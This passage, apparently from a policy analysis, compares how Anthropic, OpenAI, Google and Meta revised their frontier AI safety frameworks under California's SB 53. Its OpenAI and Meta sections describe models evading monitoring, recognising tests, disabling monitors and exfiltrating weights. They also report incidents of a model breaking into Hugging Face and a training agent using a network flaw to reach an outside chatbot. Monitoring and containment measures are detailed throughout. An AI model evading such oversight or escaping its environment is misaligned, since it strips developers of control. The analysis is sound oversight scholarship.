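Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to develop plans for auditing its security programme. The plans were expected to include independent checks of its risk assessments, audits of a sample of its controls, and periodic tests by renowned experts in breaking into systems. Version 3.0 has no such passage. Zhu found the nearest equivalent in the July 2026 compliance framework, where Anthropic states that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed, and mentions penetration testing and incident-response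 exercises. Zhu first classified the audit commitment as removed, then reclassified it as moved after a language model repeated the coding three times and found this counterpart each time. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 does not connect the two passages, so a reader would have to compare both documents to notice the change.

The new wording is weaker in detail because it omits sampling and doesn't require the testers to be renowned. But its form is stronger, since it describes reviews as already happening, while the old text only committed Anthropic to develop plans and said what it expected them to include. SB 53 also requires Anthropic to follow the document that contains the new wording, but not the one that contains the old.

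### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does, so if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

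In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three practical reasons. First, capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought that would defeat the purpose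 of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is accurate, but it also means the commitments were weaker than many people had believed, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

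Williams and Freund's larger concern is that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking the promise would have caused a scandal, but admitting high risk in a Risk Report and justifying release anyway would attract much less attention. Other companies could also loosen their policies without adopting the new reports. And because Anthropic sets its own goals, grades them and chooses the redactions, the public still has to rely largely on the company's own account. Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, they note that it kept its existing safeguards in place, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had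 crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The incentives argument is the most persuasive part of the defence, because the determination on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much room there was for judgement. The argument is a weaker justification for dropping commitments that did not depend on a threshold, such as keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

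The newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes the criticism most relevant to SB 53. It calls Anthropic's case the most important it discusses, because it reveals a kind of failure that current laws cannot address, in which a company complies with its policy by changing it. Anthropic's own statements lend the criticism some support. In December it welcomed SB 53 as a guarantee that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified, and in February it loosened its own commitments and cited competition. However, the December statement was about transparency practices, which version 3.0 expanded, and Anthropic announced the February changes at length.

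Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so to some extent. In a June 2026 policy proposal, it called for developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results (Anthropic, 2026). By contrast, SB 53 gives no California agency the power to block a model.

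### What California could enforce

Anthropic's July 2026 compliance framework describes independent reviews of its security controls as regular practice, and SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its framework. If Anthropic stopped these reviews altogether, California could seek a penalty without showing that anyone had stolen a model. The case would be much weaker if Anthropic let eighteen months pass between reviews, because "regularly" doesn't specify an interval.

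Under Anthropic's division of the two documents, if it had kept training a model in January 2026 when version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy called for a pause, it would have broken a voluntary policy but not the law. The same is true today if it publishes a Risk Report late or misses a goal in the Roadmap. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the promise to publish each new version by the date it takes effect is also voluntary.

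California could get around that division in two ways. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any document a developer produces, so a Risk Report that misstated test results could violate the law even though Anthropic was not required to write it. A broken promise is harder to bring under the ban, because Anthropic could argue that it meant the promise when it made it, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

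The other way would be to argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is a frontier AI framework whatever Anthropic calls it, since SB 53 defines a framework by its content and the policy sets out how Anthropic manages catastrophic risks. Version 3.0's footnote on definitions makes this harder to argue. Yet Anthropic also wrote in that version that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", and kept the wording in version 3.4, of July 2026. The argument would have been easier to make about version 2.2, which has no such footnote, although Anthropic had already called the policy voluntary in its December announcement. The more natural reading is still that a developer satisfies the duty with the document it designates, if that document covers what the law requires.

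The split probably made little difference to the February changes. SB 53 allows a developer to loosen its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's framework under the law, the post that accompanied version 3.0 would very likely have been enough. The split did, however, prevent California from enforcing the old promises while they were in effect.

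Anthropic can revise the compliance framework in the same way, and has done so three times. The changelog in the July version, which Zhu reproduces, lists four versions:

| Version | Date | Changes listed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised tiers in all four risk categories; early tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons; minor terminology |
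| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research again; minor terminology |

Anthropic first revised its compliance framework six days after version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It said the latest change to the framework's research threshold was meant to align it with version 3.4 of the policy, published sixteen days earlier. The voluntary policy therefore has an indirect legal effect, because when Anthropic changes a threshold there, it may change the enforceable one to match.

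The changelog doesn't show whether these revisions made the framework stricter or looser. In the March entry, Anthropic wrote only that the new tiers "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Anthropic has since removed the three earlier texts from the portal that hosts the framework, so only someone who saved a copy could compare them. Developers must publish a modified framework, but they don't have to keep old versions online. Yet a developer's conduct in April 2026 has to be judged against the framework in force that month. California could demand version 1.1 from Anthropic in an investigation, but an outsider without a saved copy has only the July text and a one-line description of what came before it.

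## OpenAI: from the Preparedness Framework to the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, and named it as its frontier AI framework under the law. (Microsoft has a separate framework with the same title.) Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept its older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, alongside the new document. But Anthropic had a compliance framework ready before 1 January and OpenAI apparently did not, so it is harder to say which promises bound OpenAI in the law's first months.

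### What applied before 28 May

OpenAI does not appear to have named any document as its SB 53 framework between 1 January and 28 May. Neither its announcement of the new framework (OpenAI, 2026) nor the framework itself mentions a predecessor under the law. OpenAI may still have named one in a less prominent place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the obvious candidate for the framework SB 53 requires. Version 2 dates from 15 April 2025, more than five months before Newsom signed the law, so it doesn't mention SB 53. It could still qualify, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content. Version 2 covers most of the ten required subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, release decisions, outside assessors, security and governance. It also partly covers internal use. For example, it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model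 with High cyber ability, a clause that later caused a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The Preparedness Framework fits SB 53 poorly in two places. It describes round-the-clock staff for security incidents and a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, but not how OpenAI would identify and respond to a critical safety incident. It also sets a much higher bar for harm. It counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 300 people could therefore be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not "severe harm" under the framework. This difference may matter less in practice, because the framework's thresholds describe what a model can do, not how many people would die. A model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon reaches the High threshold whichever definition of harm is used.

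If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework until 28 May, California could enforce the promises in it during those months, including a promise to halt development of the most dangerous models. Replacing it would then have been a material change, which OpenAI would have had to publicly justify within 30 days. The May announcement explains why the new document exists but does not discuss any promise that the new document omits. If the Preparedness Framework did not qualify, and OpenAI had posted nothing else that did, the company went almost five months without a document that the law required.

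OpenAI's announcement does little to clarify which document it relied on to comply with SB 53 when the law took effect on 1 January. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, which describes its practice, not its legal position. It also promised to assess the new framework at least once every twelve months, counting from the date SB 53 took effect, so it evidently accepts that its duties began then.

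### Risk categories and tiers

The Frontier Governance Framework serves two laws. It is OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53, and in the European Union it is the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI maintains under the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European code requires OpenAI to publish only a summary. SB 53 requires the company to follow the text it publishes, so California cannot enforce anything OpenAI left out of that summary.

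OpenAI sorts the risks into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model that evades its developer or user. It also explicitly covers the autonomous crimes listed in SB 53, on which Anthropic's announcement was unclear. OpenAI's definition of harm gives more than 50 "fatalities" as its example, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. This small slip probably has no effect, because OpenAI also says that the framework addresses catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

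Three of the categories have three tiers of capability. In cyber offence, a Tier 1 model gives help equivalent to that available from public resources, or material technical assistance with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

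The loss-of-control tiers are based on general ability and stealth. A Tier 1 model completes complex tasks, but not as well as a human expert, and deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to. A Tier 2 model does sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control".

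OpenAI calls its three tiers for loss of control exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement". The exception is puzzling, because none of the tiers measures self-improvement. Only the Preparedness Framework describes when OpenAI would consider its AI research dangerously fast. For manipulation, OpenAI calls its whole approach exploratory and sets no tiers, on the grounds that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. As with Anthropic's tiers for manipulation, that matters mainly in Europe. The unsettled tiers for loss of control matter more in California, but an exploratory tier still describes a threshold, so OpenAI does better here than Microsoft, which set no levels for loss of control.

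### Comparison with the Preparedness Framework

Much of the wording comes straight from the older policy. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 is the old High level and Tier 3 the old Critical level, almost word for word. The differences lie elsewhere:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical levels | Tiers 2 and 3 repeat them |
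| Nuclear and radiological weapons | A subject for research, with no levels | A named risk, but no tier mentions it |
| Cyber operations | High and Critical levels | Tier 3 repeats Critical; Tier 2 adapts High |
| AI self-improvement | High and Critical levels, based on the pace of research | Part of loss of control, with no measure of pace |
| Evading control | Several subjects for research, with no levels | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
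| Manipulation | Left to usage rules and other policies | A named risk with no tiers |
| Duty at High or Tier 2 | Set safeguards, which vary by risk | None specific to the tier |
| Duty at Critical or Tier 3 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None specific to the tier |
| Models covered | Any deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Models that the two laws cover |

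The Frontier Governance Framework covers a broader range of risks than the Preparedness Framework but places weaker obligations on OpenAI. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High for biological or cyber risk needs strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, and it then needs only the strong security. Critical self-improvement means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation of progress taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a model reaches Critical for any of the three risks, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate.

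The Frontier Governance Framework replaces all this with a general rule. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. The framework has no equivalent rule for development. One sentence allows OpenAI to approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable, and California could argue that this requires OpenAI to stop if the risk is not acceptable. OpenAI could reply that the sentence only gives permission, and that it wrote an express prohibition for deployment when it wanted one. OpenAI's reply seems stronger to me, because it had a clear halting clause available and did not copy it.

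The old policy also had an escape clause that the new one lacks. If another developer released a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own, provided it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly disclosed the change, and stayed more protective than the other developer. OpenAI may not need such a clause under the new framework, which lets it decide what level of risk is acceptable.

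The two frameworks also differ greatly in scope. The Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold, so it can cover a small distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. It also covers significant AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if those agents substantially advance the state of the art. The new framework applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It also applies "in some cases internally", but only to risks from a model evading oversight, and OpenAI doesn't identify the cases. This limit is probably the framework's weakest point legally, because SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives evasion of oversight as one example. An employee could, for instance, use an internal model to design a weapon without the model evading oversight.

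### Acceptable risk, incidents and decisions

To decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. A low score can help rule out a new tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached one, so OpenAI also considers evidence such as expert attempts to misuse the model and more expensive outside studies. Because users may later find ways to get more out of the model, OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound and adds a safety margin. It then makes a "holistic judgment" and records why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion.

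OpenAI does not define "acceptable" anywhere, either as a probability or by reference to a tier. It applies safeguards "as appropriate" and "may" consult outside experts. The Preparedness Framework is also flexible about safeguards, and OpenAI warns there that its long list of examples is not a checklist. But outsiders can at least compare that list with OpenAI's conduct, such as how quickly it fixes a known jailbreak.

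The steps in the process are easier to enforce than the outcome. If OpenAI released a covered model without running the tests or writing the justification, or missed a yearly assessment, California could prove a breach from the company's records without having to show that the risk was too high. Outsiders can check very little of this beyond whether OpenAI keeps its promise to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update.

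OpenAI handles incidents under an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff assess how serious the incident is, investigate its cause, contain it, and determine whether the law requires a report. OpenAI promises to meet the legal deadlines but does not restate them. This process fills the clearest gap in the Preparedness Framework, although the plan has its own definitions of an incident, which the Frontier Governance Framework does not reproduce.

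The framework names the companies responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC for SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European code, but not the person who decides whether to accept a risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, informs the justification for accepting one. For more detail, the framework refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, under which the group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

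Because of that reference, California could argue that the appendix is part of the framework and therefore binding. This argument would be harder to make for the halting clause, which the new framework does not refer to.

### Why OpenAI keeps both documents

OpenAI says it has two documents because they serve different purposes. It uses the Preparedness Framework to define and manage the most serious risks in its own way, including where its practices go beyond the law, and to advance the science of managing them. The Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. OpenAI adds that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

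This is a reasonable defence of having a broader voluntary policy, but it does not explain why the halting clause was not a relevant part. The clause concerns the models most likely to cause a catastrophe, and two of the three Critical levels reappear in the new document as Tier 3. As at Anthropic, the promise that would restrict the company most is in the document that California will find harder to enforce.

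### What OpenAI has changed since

The halting clause soon became relevant when, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached Critical for cyber operations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also cited the July incident in which one of the company's models broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security, but a significant number of other Astra workloads remained paused.

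This satisfied the clause only if OpenAI had by then specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, which is some evidence that it had. But in April 2025 it had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, and in August it still described the update as future work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model the company placed at Critical. Because Critical and Tier 3 have the same wording for cyber operations, Astra should also be at Tier 3 of the Frontier Governance Framework, where no duty to halt applies.

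OpenAI also expanded its monitoring in August. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a likely breach of a critical security boundary within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a fifth of "the machine", but the estimate is not a share of all OpenAI's computing. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and other use of models with tools, although in May it had described its environments as "continuously monitored". The two statements can both be true because the May passage concerned security and access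 to models, but readers could have taken the phrase to mean broader monitoring.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" and had not yet promised to stop training without one. It offered early guidelines and was still preparing a framework to codify them.

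The staged reviews are more definite. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, explains that a model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. The main protections change along the way:

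- During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
- During internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests how the model behaves and how easily it can be monitored, then monitors all of its use.
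- For external deployment, OpenAI runs more evaluations, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, arranges outside tests. After release it also looks for misuse across accounts.

日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an agent in training used a flaw in how its environment looked up internet addresses to send a question to an external chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert had the highest priority, that was about two hours longer than the August procedure allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

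The November rules cover internal use in much more detail than the framework of 28 May, which barely covers it. OpenAI has also gone further on outside assessment. The framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside help, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company. A blog post about safety practices is not automatically part of a frontier AI framework, though SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies to it. However, OpenAI committed in the Frontier Governance Framework to keeping that document up to date with its policies and procedures on SB 53. If OpenAI leaves the May text on internal use unchanged, California could not readily enforce the November rules, but it could ask whether OpenAI had kept that commitment.

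## Google and Meta: revising a single policy

Google and Meta each kept a single safety policy, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI now have two. On 1 January 2026, Google's policy was version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Meta's was version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), issued in February 2025 to meet the Seoul commitments. Both companies revised their policies in April 2026.

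None of these documents states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. The closest reference is a footnote in Google's April revision that links to Anthropic's announcement of its own compliance framework. Google DeepMind lists all four versions of its framework on its website without mentioning the law there, and Meta's announcement of its revision doesn't mention it either. SB 53 does not require a framework to name the law, but readers have to infer that the companies rely on these documents to comply. The inference is fairly safe, because a large frontier developer that denied that its only published policy was its SB 53 framework would be admitting that it had none.

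### Gaps on 1 January

SB 53 lists ten required subjects in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, and a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The table compares the two policies in force when the law took effect against that low standard.

| Required subject | Google, version 3.0 | Meta, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | RAND's security levels | The Seoul commitments |
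| Thresholds | Critical levels for four kinds of risk; misalignment "illustrative only" | Three risk levels, for cyber and for chemical and biological risks |
| Mitigations | Described | Described |
| Decisions | An unnamed "governance function" reviews a safety case | "A leadership team" approves release |
| Third parties | Google "may" involve them where appropriate | Outside experts where appropriate |
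| Updates | At least once a year | Expected, with no schedule |
| Security | A recommended level for most thresholds | Restricted access at the two upper levels |
| Incidents | No procedure | No procedure |
| Governance | No description | A central review process |
| Internal use | Large internal deployments, for AI research risks only | Tests of safeguards on unreleased models |

Google's policy most clearly omitted incidents and governance. Meta's policy also had no procedure for incidents, and it covered neither models that evade control nor the wider risks of using Meta's own models internally. Meta's omissions are understandable because it wrote the policy before the law required one, but it did not fill them until six months after SB 53 was signed, three months past 1 January. A company's gaps violated the law only if it had begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations by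 then, and neither policy gives any model's training compute.

### Google's version 3.1

Google published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. It keeps the Critical Capability Levels, which mark the point where a model without safeguards would pose a heightened risk of "severe" harm. The main addition is a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. A model that reaches a Tracked level goes through a similar process of safeguards and review, scaled to the smaller harm, but Google does not have to write a safety case for it.

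One Tracked level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm. The Critical level differs mainly in requiring "severe" harm, and Google gives no figure for either level of harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a researcher at GovAI, also criticises the lack of figures. The figures matter because SB 53 counts more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as catastrophic. If Google, like OpenAI, uses "severe" to mean thousands of deaths, then version 3.0 had no threshold for a chemical attack that kills 60 people, and the new level may close that gap. Google set no Tracked level for cyberattacks, so under the same definition an attack that causes $2 billion of damage could still fall below every threshold.

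The other Tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google took this wording almost unchanged from version 3.0, where it defined a Critical level for misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend). That level was only illustrative, and Google attached no conditions to it. Google now places the capability in a less serious class of harm, but it must periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research. If the risk is unacceptable, Google must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

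Version 3.0 also had a higher misalignment level, for a model that could undermine human control even while Google monitored its reasoning. Google removed this level in version 3.1 without mentioning it in the list of changes. The removal changed little in practice, because Google had no safeguard for that level and described the problem as a matter for research. But SB 53 specifically requires a framework to cover models that circumvent oversight, and the removed level was Google's clearest description of such a model.

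Google moved what remained of the misalignment section into the section on AI research. The GovAI assessment presumes that Google merged them because the two risks arise in similar ways and need similar safeguards. The merged section keeps two Critical levels. A model reaches one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

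Google now sets out its risk process in five steps:

1. It identifies risks that could be significant or severe.
2. It assesses what the model could do without safeguards, mainly through "early warning evaluations" that measure how close the model is to each threshold.
3. It applies safeguards.
4. It assesses the risk that remains, with the help of a safety case if the model has reached a Critical level.
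5. It decides whether that risk is acceptable.

Much of this was already in version 3.0, but Google made two wording changes that affect what California could enforce. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions for accepting the risk of a model at a Critical level with "if, for example". Google has removed "for example", so the conditions now read as requirements.

The other change loosens the rule for new versions of a model. Version 3.0 required a new risk assessment if a version had meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. Google describes this as deciding whether "a substantial modification has been made", which is close to SB 53's phrase for the changes that require a new transparency report. If Google uses the same test for those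 reports, it could release a clearly more capable version without a new report, as long as it thought its earlier reasoning still held. The test is probably lawful, because SB 53 leaves developers to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

Google promises to fully assess a new model's dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It sets no equivalent deadline for internal use, although SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments before using a model extensively inside the company.

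Version 3.0 recommended RAND's Security Level 2 for models that reach a misuse threshold. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and against well-resourced attackers other than states. The extra measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and checks of training data for tampering. Google also now aims to prevent unauthorised changes to the weights as well as their theft. These additions match the law more closely than any others in version 3.1, since SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". They would still be hard to enforce, because Google does not commit to any particular measure and can accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what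 other developers apply to similar models.

The new governance section is three sentences long. Google states that it has a comprehensive governance structure, that it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation, and that legal, compliance and safety reviews have escalation procedures. The GovAI assessment criticises Google for not saying who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach governance, but Google discloses little more than that it has a governance structure. Its treatment of incidents is weaker still. Google mentions detecting, responding to and reporting them only as part of the monitoring it hopes to learn from.

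SB 53 may not have caused any of these changes. Europe's code of practice covers many of the same subjects, and Google was already using the European term "systemic risk" in version 3.0. One small edit does bring Google's text closer to California's law. Google used to promise to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises only to review it that often, which is the minimum SB 53 requires.

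The law also requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and new thresholds with their own conditions are surely material. Yet version 3.1 was the only version that Google released without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The list of changes gives a purpose only for the security standard. To justify the other changes, Google would have to rely on remarks elsewhere in the document, such as its explanation that Tracked levels capture risks that appear at lower levels of capability. Those remarks may be enough, because SB 53 does not say how detailed a justification must be.

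### Meta's version 2

Meta dated its revision 7 April 2026 and announced it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new text, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, never mentions SB 53 but is often close to its wording. Meta now defines frontier models partly by the law's threshold of 10^26 operations and, like the law, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Meta promises to publish "a justification for the modification" when it updates the framework, and uses the phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a scenario about AI that controls machines. This overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not show how much of the revision was due to the law.

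Version 2 fills several of the gaps in version 1.1. Meta will review the framework at least once a year. The framework names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who assign a model's risk level and decide on deployment, which is much more specific than Google's governance section. Meta will also assess catastrophic risk from internal use and give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate", although SB 53 requires these summaries every three months unless the developer notifies the state in writing of another reasonable schedule. In two sentences on incidents, Meta says it has a response programme and reports critical incidents "as appropriate", but the law does not leave that reporting to a developer's discretion.

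The largest addition is loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have major effects on the world, and have no practical way of regaining control. Meta tracks two protections whose failure could lead to disaster, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it in operation, rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow. Testing could fail if a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, or if AI research speeds up so much that new abilities appear faster than Meta can evaluate them. Monitoring could fail if a model disables the monitors or learns to avoid detection.

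Meta begins with fairly simple checks. One is whether the model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Another is whether it can pursue a competing side task without doing its main task much worse. If the model passes any of these checks, Meta runs harder tests, such as whether it can do research typical of a senior engineer's work on improving AI at Meta. If those tests suggest that the model would substantially contribute to a loss of control, Meta analyzes it further, including through safety cases, to decide how serious the risk is.

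Meta still sets no thresholds for some of the harms in SB 53, which it calls "emerging" subjects that need more research. These include radiological and nuclear weapons, AI that directs drones or other machines to injure people, and a model that copies its own weights out of the company. Meta says it left out nuclear weapons because materials are harder to obtain than expert information. This argument is reasonable under SB 53, which covers only foreseeable and material risks. Leaving out models that escape is harder to defend, because evading the developer's control is one of the three kinds of incident in the law. Meta says only that methods for assessing these risks are not ready.

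### What Meta's risk levels require

Meta kept three risk levels but changed both the tests for reaching them and what follows:

| Level | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop development" if the model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "Develop with mitigations" if further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
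| High | "Do not release" if the model gives significant help towards a scenario | "Deploy with mitigations" if deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Moderate | "Release" | "Deploy" |

Meta's underlying rules changed less than its labels, though the new labels look like a retreat. Under version 1.1, Meta could already resume work on a critical model once it had identified adequate safeguards, and could reduce the risk of a high-risk model to moderate. Meta did remove the explicit instruction to pause development of a critical model while it investigated. It lists the new labels in its change log, but says in its announcement only that the update "strengthens how we make deployment decisions".

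The replacement for that instruction is less clear. In the table of risk levels, Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". In the accompanying text, it says it must first implement and validate safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which is stricter than version 1.1. It also says the security needed for such a model is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", so work might have to stop anyway. California could reasonably hold Meta to the stricter passage, but Meta could cite the table in response.

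Version 2 is also stricter because it replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute". Under version 1.1, a model was critical only if a threat scenario would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies had equally capable models, arguably neither would meet that test. Under the new wording, a model only has to be a material factor, although Meta kept the old test for one of the two routes to the critical level.

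Version 2 also contains numbers, where Meta had previously said that a fixed set of quantitative measures was not possible. For cyberattacks, it starts with simple hacking exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. A success rate below 75% in every category means the risk is moderate or lower. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally high-risk, and Meta will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. This first test is quite sensitive, because a model with only a 13% chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt would solve it within ten attempts about 75% of the time:

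1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

Meta's standards for safeguards look more lenient. It requires at least 80% of responses on BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for making biological weapons, to be refusals or otherwise safe. Under a typical set of attacks, the minimum is 40%. One of its standards for loss of control is a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty. Meta presents these figures as illustrative, so California would struggle to treat missing one as a violation in itself.

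Meta also changed its position on open release. In version 1.1, it said it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", as it had with its Llama models. In version 2, Meta dropped that statement and treated open release as one option among several. Muse Spark, the leading model that Meta launched with the new framework, was a closed release.

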